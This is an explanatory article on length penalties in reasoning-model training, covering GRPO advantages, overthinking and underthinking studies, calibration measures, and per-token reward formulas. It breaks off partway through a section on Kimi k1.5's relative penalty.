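# Length Penalties in the Training of Reasoning Models and Their Effects on Accuracy and Calibration

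## Why reasoning models think at length, and what it means to charge them for it

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it gives its answer. Developers train such models mainly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and the training program strengthens whatever led to high scores. Traces often lengthen under this training and can run to tens of thousands of tokens, which are units of text averaging about three quarters of an English word. Long traces take time and electricity, so many developers now add a length penalty, a part of the training reward that makes a longer attempt score lower than a shorter one of equal quality. The penalty makes a model cheaper to run, but it can also change how often the model is right, how much it checks its own work and how reliable its stated confidence is.

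Raschka (2026) points out in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that "reasoning" means only that these models output a step-by-step trace, not that they reason as people do. Asked "What is 17 × 24?", an ordinary language model might reply "408" at once. A reasoning model might first write: "17 × 24 is 17 × 20 plus 17 × 4. That is 340 + 68 = 408. Check: 24 × 17 = 240 + 168 = 408." It would then give 408 as its answer. The trace takes a few dozen tokens, while the answer alone takes one or two. About a third of the trace is a check that did not change the answer, but the same check would have exposed the error if the model had added 340 and 68 to get 398.

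### Training on answers a program can check

Mathematics and programming suit reinforcement learning because a program can grade the result. It compares a mathematical answer with the known one, or runs code against test cases, and scores the attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. This score does not depend on the trace. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek published its training method, describes a reward for its first model, R1-Zero, that adds only an equally weighted score for putting the working between the required tags, and has no term for length.

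In each training step, the model makes several complete attempts, called rollouts, at each problem. DeepSeek used 32 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. A checker scores the rollouts, and the algorithm computes each one's advantage, which measures how far its reward is above or below the average for that problem. The algorithm then adjusts the model to make the tokens in above-average rollouts more probable and those in below-average rollouts less probable. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to the key part of the reasoning, a detour, or a check of earlier work.

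The most common formula for the advantage comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced an algorithm named Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a group has four rollouts. Three are short and wrong, at 250, 300 and 400 tokens. The fourth takes 900 tokens, corrects a mistake along the way and gets the right answer. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The successful rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. With two successes and two failures, the advantages would be +1 and −1. With four successes, every reward would equal the mean, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn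 nothing from the problem.

Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges the advantages on questions that nearly all or nearly none of the rollouts get right, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. A single correct rollout among sixteen receives an advantage of 3.87, almost four times what a correct rollout receives when half the group is correct. If that single correct rollout happened to be long, training strongly reinforces whatever made it long.

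### Why traces grow

The 900-token rollout was rewarded because its answer was right, but the update also made the rest of its behavior more probable, including going back to check. Extra working sometimes corrects an answer, and this reward doesn't penalize it, so a model can only gain from it. R1-Zero's training fits this account. Its accuracy on the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% while its average response grew steadily longer. Partway through, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and length both jumped, presumably because the old limit had been cutting off attempts that would have succeeded.

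Some of the growth, though, may be a side effect of how GRPO computes its update. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, observed that GRPO divides each response's update by its number of tokens, so long wrong answers are penalised less per token. An advantage of −0.58 puts about −0.0023 on each token of a 250-token response, but only a tenth of that on each token of a 2,500-token one. When Liu and colleagues removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, a small model's responses still lengthened as its reward rose, but they did not keep growing once the reward levelled off, and wrong answers became much shorter. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports a consistent result, in which a model trained on both right and wrong attempts wrote longer outputs than one trained only on right ones.

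*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite effect from nearly the same change. In its experiments on a model with 104 billion parameters, responses stayed about the same length with the division by length and grew without it. The two findings may be compatible, because the division weakens the training signal on long rollouts whether that signal rewards or penalizes them. It would then discourage length less when most long rollouts fail, and encourage it less when most succeed. If so, the effect of the division depends on the model and the problems, and neither version of the formula is neutral about length in practice.

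Traces also lengthen on questions that don't need longer reasoning. Tang and colleagues tracked easy questions that the model already answered correctly on its first rollout and found that the responses kept growing, which they called "length inertia". Raising the maximum response from about 16,000 to about 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average length but increased reward only marginally. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) provides a cleaner test by examining questions that every rollout in the group answered correctly from the start. All the advantages on these questions are zero, so they don't directly push the model toward longer responses, yet the responses to them still lengthened. The model probably picks up habits of doubt and re-examination on hard problems and then applies them to easy ones. This is one source of overthinking, or reasoning past the point where it improves the answer.

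Responses often grow longer during training, but far from always. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the median response of two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters got shorter. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO shrank responses to questions about sound almost to nothing. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested a reward based on the log-probability that the model gives to a reference answer. On questions without a checkable answer, traces fell to about ten tokens and never recovered. The paper suggests that the initial drop occurred because longer traces happened to have lower reward at the start of training. A survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, describes outputs that first shrink and later lengthen. These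 results are easier to understand if reinforcement learning has no built-in bias toward length and mostly follows whatever relation between length and reward appears in the model's own rollouts at the time.

### When a further step of thought is worth its cost

How long ought a reasoner to go on? The question is much older than language models. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, trace it to 1968, when James Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed choosing computations by how much they should improve a decision. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a theory of metareasoning, or reasoning about how to reason, and set it out in "Principles of Metareasoning" (1991). Their rule is that a further step of thought is worth taking only if the improvement it is expected to bring exceeds its cost. When no available step passes that test, the reasoner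 should stop and act. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, restate the quantity involved, which in words is

value of a computation = expected value of the best action after it − expected value of the best action now − cost of the computation

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and the current answer has a 70% chance of being right. A check that would raise that chance to 78% on average brings an expected improvement of 0.08, so it is worth making if the penalty for it is 0.02. If the next check would add only 0.01, the reasoner should stop. The best amount of thinking therefore falls as the penalty rises. Hay and colleagues prove that the expected number of steps under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the penalty per step. In the example, perfect information would raise the chance from 70% to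 100%, so with a penalty of 0.02 per step the best policy takes at most 15 steps on average, though it may take many more on an unlucky problem.

Applying the rule one step at a time is risky. Hay and colleagues show that a reasoner who considers only whether the next step is worth its computation tends to stop too early, since changing one's mind often takes several steps. Ten lines of an alternative proof might overturn an answer that the first line alone would rarely improve. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, had already found the single-step assumption untenable in general, although their Othello program soundly beat a standard search method while examining significantly fewer positions. A length penalty does not build in this mistake, because it weighs the length of a whole rollout against its final result. A long detour that ends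 in a right answer can still score better than stopping early if the penalty is small enough.

### Natural costs and imposed costs

In the original theory, the drawback of thinking is a natural one, usually the time it takes and sometimes the energy. This applies to language models too, because every token occupies a processor, uses electricity and keeps someone waiting, and the developer or the customer pays for it.

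The trainer sets the length penalty as part of the reward. De Sabbata and colleagues scored each trace by how much it raised the log-probability of the correct answer, minus γ times the number of tokens in it. They set γ at 0.1 to bring the penalty and the benefit to a similar scale, not to reflect the cost of electricity. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a simpler scheme, in which a correct answer earns 1 − γ × length and a wrong one earns 0. Here too, γ is chosen to suit the training, and it has to be small enough that length does not outweigh correctness. If γ is 0.00005, a penalty of 0.05 per thousand tokens, then a correct attempt of 2,000 tokens earns 0.90 and one of 6,000 tokens earns 0.70.

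A trainer could base the penalty per token on the actual cost of computation, but the method doesn't require this, and the two can diverge. If electricity became free, a model trained with a high penalty would still write short traces. A maximum length also penalizes long traces, but less gradually. Tokens up to the limit carry no penalty, but an attempt still unfinished at the limit loses its reward for accuracy.

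A length penalty can work without the model weighing it or even having any information about it. Training compares finished rollouts. If two are correct, the one that stopped after a single check now scores higher than the one that stopped after three, and the update makes stopping at that point more probable. Over thousands of updates the model acquires habits of stopping, much as it acquired habits of continuing when length was not penalized. These habits can track difficulty to some extent. The models that De Sabbata and colleagues trained used 23 to 32% fewer tokens than a comparison method that rewarded correctness alone, with generally higher accuracy, and they saved proportionally more on questions that the original model could answer without any working. But these were small models on fairly short tasks, with traces of a couple of hundred tokens. The spillover in *Anti-Length Shift*,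 where wordiness learned on hard problems spread to easy ones, suggests that brevity learned on easy problems could also spread to hard ones.

An effort setting is an instruction, such as low, high or max, that a user gives a model after training, whereas a length penalty acts during training, while the model's parameters are still changing. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that takes a number for effort, with public presets at 50, 75 and 100. Accuracy rises with the number, most steeply at the lower end. Users choose a setting based on waiting time and the bill. A correlation between trace length and correctness in a finished model may have little to do with either the setting or the penalty. Hard problems lead to both longer traces and more errors, so long traces can be associated with wrong answers even when cutting them short would cause more errors.

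### Accuracy and calibration

When a model can attempt the same problem repeatedly, its accuracy can be measured in two ways. Sample accuracy is the share of single attempts that are correct, while modal accuracy is the share of problems on which the model's most frequent answer is correct. The gap can be large. R1-Zero scored 77.9% on the AIME in single attempts and 86.7% by majority vote over several attempts.

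A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Two widely used measures of calibration are the expected calibration error and the Brier score. The expected calibration error is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins of answers sorted by stated confidence, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability that an answer is right and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is not. Lower is better for both.

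A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly can still be badly calibrated. For example, its stated confidence might be 100% on 60 questions, of which it gets 54 right, and 50% on the other 40, of which it gets 36 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 40 percentage points, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.22. In the Brier score, the six wrong answers at 100% confidence contribute 1 each and the 40 answers at 50% contribute 0.25 each, for a total of 16 over 100 questions, or 0.16.

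If the model had given the same answers but stated 90% confidence every time, its calibration error would have been zero and its Brier score 0.09. Its confidence would still not have helped find the ten mistakes. A model that stated 100% on its right answers and 0% on its wrong ones would also have a calibration error of zero, but its Brier score would be zero too. Unlike calibration error, the Brier score therefore reflects whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

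Neither the 1-or-0 correctness reward nor a per-token penalty depends on the model's confidence. A wrong answer loses the same amount whether the model was 55% or 99% sure of it. The second calculation of 17 × 24 confirmed the answer of 408, so it added nothing to the correctness reward, and a per-token penalty would have lowered the score. Such checks are common, since Hu and colleagues report that reflection in finished models mostly confirms an answer and rarely changes it. A confirming check is still evidence that a model could use when stating its confidence, but a per-token penalty favors removing it.

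## Overthinking and underthinking

A length penalty can save tokens without reducing accuracy only if part of the reasoning was unnecessary. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) published the first detailed measurements of unnecessary reasoning in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* They asked several models "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?" and found that reasoning models used about twenty times as many tokens as ordinary language models to give the same answer. One response, from the early reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, used 901 tokens and contained 13 solutions. The first solution reached 5 after 39 tokens. In later ones, the model counted objects, checked the sum by subtraction, and converted the numbers to binary and Roman numerals.

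The pattern held on real test problems, from elementary arithmetic to competition mathematics. When a response contained a correct answer, its first solution was correct more than 92% of the time, and that solution generally took up less than 60% of the tokens. The models also gave more solutions to easier problems. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.6 solutions on the easier problems in MATH500, a set of competition problems, and 3.9 on the harder ones, although its responses to the harder ones were longer overall. The second solution often reused the first one's method, which makes it a weak check because it can repeat the same mistake.

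### Three definitions of overthinking

Researchers use the word "overthinking" in at least three ways. The broadest definition covers all tokens that add no accuracy. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (Zhang, Mohananey et al., 2025) applies this definition by running the same model with reasoning on and off. If the model answers a question correctly with reasoning off, all the extra length with reasoning on counts as overthinking.

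Chen and colleagues instead count the tokens that follow the first correct answer in the response. Their efficiency score is

efficiency = average over all questions of (tokens up to the first correct answer / total tokens)

where a question with no correct answer anywhere in the response scores zero. The response to 2 + 3 scores 39/901, or 4.3%. On full test sets, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 scored between 42% and 52%.

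The narrowest definition includes only reasoning that turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

Suppose a model is asked how many divisors 360 has. With reasoning off, it correctly answers 24. With reasoning on, it writes 1,000 tokens. It factors 360 and reaches 24 at token 200, then lists the divisors and confirms 24 at token 500. It then considers whether 1 and 360 should count, and by token 800 it has changed its answer to 22. Finally, it rereads the question and goes back to 24. The table applies each definition to this trace and to two variations of the example.

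| Definition of overthinking | Trace as described | Same trace, but the model answers 18 with reasoning off | Same trace, but it ends at token 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens that add no accuracy | 1,000 | 0 | 800 |
| Tokens after the first correct answer | 800 | 800 | 600 |
| Correct answer turned wrong | No | No | Yes |

The last column is the awkward one for a length penalty, because the shortest trace is the only one that gets the question wrong.

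Counting the tokens after the first correct answer also relies on hindsight. The answer 24 is still unconfirmed at token 200, and the check that follows would have been useful if the model had miscounted. Comparing results with reasoning on and off has the same problem. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the large open model Qwen3-235B-A22B got 74.8% right with reasoning off and 91.5% with it on, while its average response grew from 118 to 1,022 words. They estimate that 80% of the extra reasoning brought no measurable gain, but the model had no sure way to identify in advance which questions needed it.

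To avoid hindsight, a definition of overthinking has to average over many questions. Zhang and colleagues propose that a model overthinks once a further step raises its average accuracy by less than a chosen threshold. This is close to Russell and Wefald's rule for when to stop thinking, with the threshold in place of the utility lost by taking another step. Zhang and colleagues tested their definition on date arithmetic over hundreds or thousands of days, dividing each reasoning trace into steps that each proposed an answer. Qwen3-235B-A22B was right 63% of the time after eight steps, but only 53% when it reasoned to the end. The smaller Qwen3-32B levelled off at about 85% after eight steps.

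A simple stopping rule, which ended the trace once the model had confirmed an answer twice in a row, roughly halved the output of both models. The larger model's accuracy stayed at 62%, but the smaller one's fell to 69%. Waiting for a third confirmation brought the smaller model back to 80%. The smaller model evidently depended on repeated checks that the larger one didn't need, so the right amount of checking differs even between models of the same family.

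### Right answers that further reasoning spoils

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, measured how often a model reaches the right answer and then loses it. They split each trace into steps at its line breaks, cut it off after each step, and added a sentence announcing that the model had suddenly got the answer, which forced it to give one. They also forced an answer before the first step. On the divisor question, this method would place the first correct answer at zero tokens, since the model could say 24 without any working.

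Most of the experiments used five models that reason about images, on six sets of questions about diagrams, charts and geometry. The models often needed little or no written reasoning for the questions they could solve. On AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, R1-VL scored 79.6% with no reasoning and 80.3% with its full reasoning. Stopping the reasoning at the first correct answer would have raised the score to 88.1%, because on 7.8% of the questions the model had the right answer at some stage but ended with a wrong one.

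Caldarella and colleagues found larger gaps in two text-only models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and on the 2025 AIME.

| Model and test | No reasoning | Full trace | Stopped at first correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3, AIME | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| InternS1, AIME | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% |

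Reasoning clearly helped both models. The results in the last column can't be achieved in practice, because stopping at the first correct answer requires knowing the answer, and they probably overstate the problem. Qwen3's traces on GPQA averaged about 125 steps, which gave the model over a hundred chances to answer each question, and some answers to multiple-choice questions will be right by luck. Caldarella and colleagues reply that models spoiled correct answers more often on free-form questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), the opposite of what luck would produce. That is a fair point, although the free-form questions may also have been harder. Luck explains less on the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, but the AIME has only 30 problems a year, so its percentages are rough.

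Another model compared the last correct stage of 4,842 traces that ended in a wrong answer with their final version to identify what went wrong. Most of the errors were misreadings of the image or logical errors, and arithmetic errors were never the most common kind. In one case, a model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web, then changed its answer to herring, although herring increased in its own explanation.

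Caldarella and colleagues report that ending traces early increased the share of questions with a spoiled answer. They stopped a trace once the forced answer had stayed the same for a set number of steps. Requiring five steps cut the average length from 17.2 steps to 8.9 and accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%, while the share of questions with a spoiled answer rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. Requiring only two steps cut the length to 5.1 steps and accuracy to 63.2%, and the share rose to 14.1%.

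The 18.4% is hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. Correct and spoiled answers together come to 76.6% at full length and 82.7% under the five-step rule, but shortening should not raise the total, because a shortened trace can't contain a correct answer that the full trace lacks. The fall in accuracy is better evidence, since accuracy would have risen if early stopping had mainly caught right answers before the model spoiled them. Some traces presumably stopped during a temporary mistake, like the divisor trace that ends at token 800.

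Training a model to choose when to reason may work somewhat better. DualMind-VLM, which was trained to decide whether a question needs any reasoning, wrote traces half as long as those of VL-Rethinker, which was trained to think more. Their accuracy was almost equal, and DualMind-VLM spoiled 8.6% of answers, compared with 11.1% for VL-Rethinker. But the two models were trained separately, so the difference may have other causes.

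The case for stopping is clearest when a question lacks a fact needed to answer it. Suppose pens cost $2 each and the question is how much Maria spent, with no mention of how many she bought. Reasoning cannot supply the missing number, so the useful response is to point out the gap and stop. The survey by Hu and colleagues describes models that identify such a gap early but then produce long passages of self-doubt and speculation about what the user meant. It also describes models that keep reasoning after an instruction to answer directly, or that discard a correct answer supplied in the prompt and start again.

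### Scoring both faults together

The opposite fault is underthinking, which means stopping, or dropping a promising line of reasoning, before working it through. On a test that measured only wasted tokens, models that barely reason would score best. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) therefore combine easy and hard questions in *OptimalThinkingBench*. The easy set has 1,460 questions, such as how long a one-meter steel rod is in centimeters. The hard set has 550 puzzles and 60 competition mathematics problems. For the hard set, they chose tasks on which a small model with reasoning beat a much larger model without it by more than 10 points.

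The score on hard questions is accuracy, regardless of length. On easy questions, it is the area under a curve that plots the share of questions answered correctly within each token limit, from 0 to 1,000. A correct answer that took n reasoning tokens therefore scores 1 − n/1,000, and one that took more than 1,000 scores zero. This has the same form as a length penalty of 1 per thousand tokens, twenty times the penalty of 0.05 in the earlier example. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is closer to the lower one.

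Among the 33 models tested by October 2025, OpenAI's o3 had the highest overall score, 71.1. It averaged 235 reasoning tokens on easy questions and got 65.0% of the hard ones right. With reasoning on, Qwen3-235B-A22B scored only 23.2 overall. It answered 98.3% of the easy questions correctly but used an average of 1,632 tokens, so its score on them was only 14.6. Turning reasoning off lowered its accuracy on hard questions from 55.5% to 18.9% but raised its overall score to 31.7. The order of the two modes depends on the 1,000-token limit and would reverse with a limit of 10,000.

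The separate results for easy and hard questions are more informative, especially for methods meant to shorten reasoning. Aggarwal and colleagues tested six models that other researchers had modified for this purpose. All six used fewer tokens on easy questions, but five became less accurate on hard ones. Qwen3-8B lost the most accuracy after training with L1, a method that adds a length term to the reward. Its traces on hard questions became 65% shorter, and its accuracy on them fell from 47.7% to 34.6%.

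The exception was a 7-billion-parameter model trained with AdaptThink, which also includes length in the reward. It used 82% fewer tokens on easy questions but only 13% fewer on hard ones, where its accuracy rose from 23.6% to 25.4%. This suggests that a reward that includes length can remove mostly unnecessary reasoning.

One obstacle is that models' estimates of difficulty depend partly on superficial features. When Aggarwal and colleagues added irrelevant options to easy multiple-choice questions, each extra option lengthened the reasoning by about 42 tokens. Models also produced long traces for questions with numerical answers, even when the answer was a simple fact.

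### Switching away from a promising idea

In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, the main study of underthinking, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked at how often reasoning models switch from one approach to another, often signalled by a word such as "alternatively". On the 2024 AIME, wrong responses contained 418% more switches than correct ones and used 225% more tokens. Ordinary language models showed no significant difference in length between right and wrong responses.

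A hard problem could lead to both switching and errors, so these figures don't show that switching causes errors. Switching is also often sensible. *SmartSwitch* (2025) counts it as underthinking only when it is hasty and frequent, and finds more underthinking on harder problems and in wrong answers. The question is whether models abandon ideas that would have worked.

Wang and colleagues extracted each line of thought from the wrong responses and asked two other models whether it could lead to the known answer. Over 70% of the wrong responses contained at least one line that the models approved. In a check of this method, however, the models wrongly approved about 18% of lines that had ended in a wrong answer. If such mistakes were independent, a response with ten lines that could not lead to the answer would have an 87% chance of containing at least one approved line. The 70% figure could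 therefore come largely from judging errors.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues made switching words less likely during the first 600 tokens of each new line of thought, without retraining the models. QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 38.3% to 44.1%. DeepSeek-R1 made fewer than half as many switches, and its accuracy rose from 73.8% to 74.8%. Accuracy should have fallen if the models had been switching only away from bad ideas, so premature switching does cause some errors, but it seems to account for few of the stronger model's errors.

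### Why total length measures neither fault

One of QwQ-32B-Preview's responses shows that a long trace can still develop its ideas too little. The model correctly recognized that the problem's two equations resembled those of ellipses. After 411 tokens, it had set the two expressions equal, a sound approach that it then abandoned. It went through 24 more lines of thought and ended with a guess after 7,681 tokens.

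Wang and colleagues score underthinking in a wrong response as the share of tokens that come after the first promising line of thought. For this trace, that is 1 − 411/7,681, or about 95%. The share of tokens after the first correct answer to 2 + 3 is 1 − 39/901, or about 96%. The shares are nearly equal even though the faults are opposite. Stopping the addition after 39 tokens would have kept the right answer, but stopping the other trace after 411 would have left a good idea and no answer. The second problem needed more work on one approach and less on the other 24. The terms overlap, since Hu and colleagues list this kind of switching between approaches as a form of overthinking.

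*Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (Su, Healey and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models write more when a problem requires it. The study collected ten responses to each question from two models with 1.5 billion parameters. On MATH, a large set of competition problems, wrong responses averaged more than 6,000 tokens and correct ones fewer than 3,000. Difficulty probably explains much of that gap. The experiment also capped responses at about 8,000 tokens, so some long attempts may have failed only because they reached the limit. Comparing responses to the same question removes the effect of difficulty, and in that comparison the most accurate responses ranked between the shortest and the fourth shortest of the ten.

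Length followed difficulty fairly well on questions the models could answer. DeepScaler-1.5B-Preview, one of the two models, averaged 1,691 tokens on MATH problems that both solved every time and 2,833 on those that only it solved every time. On harder problems the relationship became erratic. The same model averaged 5,846 tokens on problems that both models failed every time, but 6,646 on problems that only the other model failed every time. Su and colleagues interpret such shorter responses to harder problems as underthinking. But if a model can't solve a problem, it is better for it to stop sooner, and these averages don't show whether more tokens would have led to a correct answer.

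Some long traces fail for reasons that a better length would not fix. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, studied tasks that require keeping exact track of a changing state, such as the order of a set of items after many rearrangements. The reasoning steps were necessary, but each one could introduce an error. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 moves and 34% of those that needed 30. Training on traces of the best length improved accuracy by only 0.9 points. Letting models run code helped far more. Across twelve models, accuracy was 76 to 94% with code, compared with 17 to 42% for written reasoning alone.

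Su and colleagues also trained their two models to prefer the shorter of two responses, whether or not either was correct. Average length fell by about 30 to 60%, and accuracy fluctuated without a marked decline. Most of the reduction came from wrong responses, while correct ones became 10 to 25% shorter. Shortening a wrong response does no harm if the model had no useful idea, but if it had dropped an approach that would have worked, using more tokens on that approach could have produced a right answer.

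## The reward formulas that put a price on tokens

Trainers who want shorter traces combine the reward for correctness with a term based on token count. Most published formulas follow one of four designs. The first subtracts a fixed amount for every token in a correct answer. The second penalizes a correct answer for being longer than other correct answers to the same problem. The third penalizes only traces that approach or pass a limit, and the fourth states a target length in the prompt and penalizes departures from it. Newer methods often use these designs as baselines. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026), for example, compares its own method with a hard cut-off, a penalty that begins near the limit, and a relative penalty.

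### A fixed price per token

The simplest design is the linear deduction already introduced from *Think Dense, Not Long*:

R = 1 − γ × length for a correct answer, and R = 0 for a wrong one

The hard case for this reward is a choice between a short style of reasoning and a longer one that is right more often. Suppose the short style uses 2,000 tokens and is right 80% of the time, while the long style uses 10,000 tokens and is right 90% of the time. With γ stated per thousand tokens, the average rewards are

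short style: 0.8 × (1 − 2γ) = 0.8 − 1.6γ

long style: 0.9 × (1 − 10γ) = 0.9 − 9γ

The two styles earn equal reward when 7.4γ = 0.1, which is a penalty of about 0.0135 per thousand tokens. Above that, the short style earns more, so training shortens responses but lowers accuracy by ten points. At the penalty of 0.05 used in the earlier examples, the short style earns 0.72 and the long one 0.45.

The model loses accuracy because it uses one style for every problem. Suppose that, out of 100 problems, the short style always solves the same 80, and the long style solves those and ten more. A model that could tell the problems apart would use the long style only on the extra ten. It would keep its 90% accuracy and, at a price of 0.05, earn an average reward of 0.77, more than either style alone. This would remain the best policy up to a price of 0.1, at which a correct answer of 10,000 tokens earns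 nothing. How much accuracy a model loses at a fixed price therefore depends partly on how well it recognizes which problems need more work.

The trainer rarely knows these numbers in advance, and they change as the model improves. *LEASH*, by Li, Ma and colleagues, therefore describes fixed length penalties as hard to tune.

*Think Dense, Not Long* tested the linear deduction on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, the model's responses shrank from 1,683 tokens to 421 and its accuracy fell from 81.2% to 76.1%. Training without a length penalty raised accuracy to 85.1%. On the much harder 2025 AIME, the penalized model scored 23.3%, compared with 21.9% before training and 25.0% after training without the penalty. The two training runs also computed advantages differently, so the penalty may not explain all of the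 difference in accuracy between them.

Surprisingly, performance fell most on the easiest test. A likely reason is that when every rollout on an easy problem is correct, only length distinguishes them, so every update on that problem favors shorter ones. On a hard problem, the reward still depends mainly on whether the answer is right.

### A price relative to other correct answers

A thousand extra tokens mean little on a competition problem and a great deal on a simple sum. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, therefore compare each correct answer with the other correct answers to the same problem. Their reward is

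R = correct × (1 − α × σ(z))

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and z is the answer's length minus the mean length of the correct answers, divided by the standard deviation of those lengths. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts z to a number between 0 and 1, and α sets the largest possible deduction. With α at 0.4, the rewards are as follows.

| Length of a correct answer | z | σ(z) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
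| One standard deviation below the mean | −1 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| At the mean | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| One standard deviation above the mean | 1 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

A correct answer earns more than 0.6 regardless of its length, and a wrong one earns 0. The penalty per token depends on how much answer lengths vary for the problem. If the standard deviation is 500 tokens, moving from z = −1 to z = 1 adds 1,000 tokens and lowers a correct answer's reward by 0.18. If it is 5,000 tokens, the same reduction is spread over 10,000 tokens.

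Arora and Zanette prove that, in a simplified setting, the policy with the highest reward still answers every problem correctly. The proof assumes that the model can learn to produce only correct responses to each problem, so it never has to choose between accuracy and length. A real model more often chooses between styles that differ in accuracy. If it used the short and long styles from the earlier example about equally often, their lengths would be at roughly z = −1 and z = 1, and the short style would receive more reward once α passed about 0.23. The threshold would be the same if the styles used 2,000 and 2,100 tokens, because z measures only relative length, so a relative penalty can favor giving up ten points of accuracy to save 100 tokens.

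Arora and Zanette also had to drop GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, so they only subtracted the average reward of the other rollouts. If all the rollouts are correct and their rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, the division gives the shortest rollout an advantage of √3, or about 1.73, whatever the value of α. A small α then penalizes length as strongly as a large one. When Arora and Zanette tried the division, length and accuracy both fell sharply. The γ in the linear deduction cancels out in the same way when every rollout is correct.

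Two models were trained for 100 steps on 3,200 mathematics problems, with eight responses per problem. These results are for the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 92.6%, 1,626 tokens | 93.3%, 4,044 tokens | 55.7%, 13,173 tokens |
| α = 0 (no penalty) | 93.6%, 1,346 tokens | 92.7%, 3,340 tokens | 53.7%, 11,725 tokens |
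| α = 0.05 | 92.7%, 943 tokens | 92.3%, 3,259 tokens | 56.0%, 10,768 tokens |
| α = 0.1 | 91.7%, 813 tokens | 92.1%, 2,824 tokens | 51.3%, 10,893 tokens |
| α = 0.2 | 88.9%, 249 tokens | 88.3%, 1,978 tokens | 53.3%, 9,209 tokens |
| α = 0.4 | 82.3%, 106 tokens | 83.3%, 1,719 tokens | 51.3%, 9,832 tokens |

With α at 0.1, the model used 50% fewer tokens on GSM8K, 30% fewer on MATH500 and 17% fewer on the AIME, and its accuracy fell by 0.9, 1.2 and 4.4 points respectively. Only part of these savings came from the penalty, since training without it had already cut length by 17%, 17% and 11%. The paper's summary reports the savings on GSM8K and MATH500 alongside a slight accuracy gain on the AIME, but that gain came from a different model, trained with α at 0.05. The AIME figures are also noisy, because they rest on ten attempts at each of 30 problems, and accuracy moves up and down as α rises.

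At the highest setting, the model lost about ten percentage points of accuracy on both GSM8K and MATH500, and its average GSM8K response shrank by 93%, to 106 tokens. The original model wrote more than a page when asked for 1 + 1, while the model trained at α = 0.4 wrote a few lines.

These runs were short, and the method seems to do worse in longer ones. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization*, applied the same reward while repeating the published DeepScaleR training recipe. Accuracy on MATH500 ended at 57.8%, compared with 81.4% under the ordinary reward, while responses were half as long. Some of that loss may come from GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, also saw training accuracy fall at first under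 this reward while the total reward rose. The formula favors shorter answers at every length, because the mean falls as answers shorten, and an answer slightly longer than the new mean is still penalized more than shorter ones. It remains in use, for example in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), which applies it to three models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters.

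### Charging wrong answers too

Arora and Zanette's penalty applies only to correct answers, but an earlier relative penalty also charged some wrong ones. The Chinese company Moonshot AI described it in *Kimi k1.5* (2025), the technical report on its reasoning model of that name. For each problem, the formula places a response between the shortest and the longest in its group:

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

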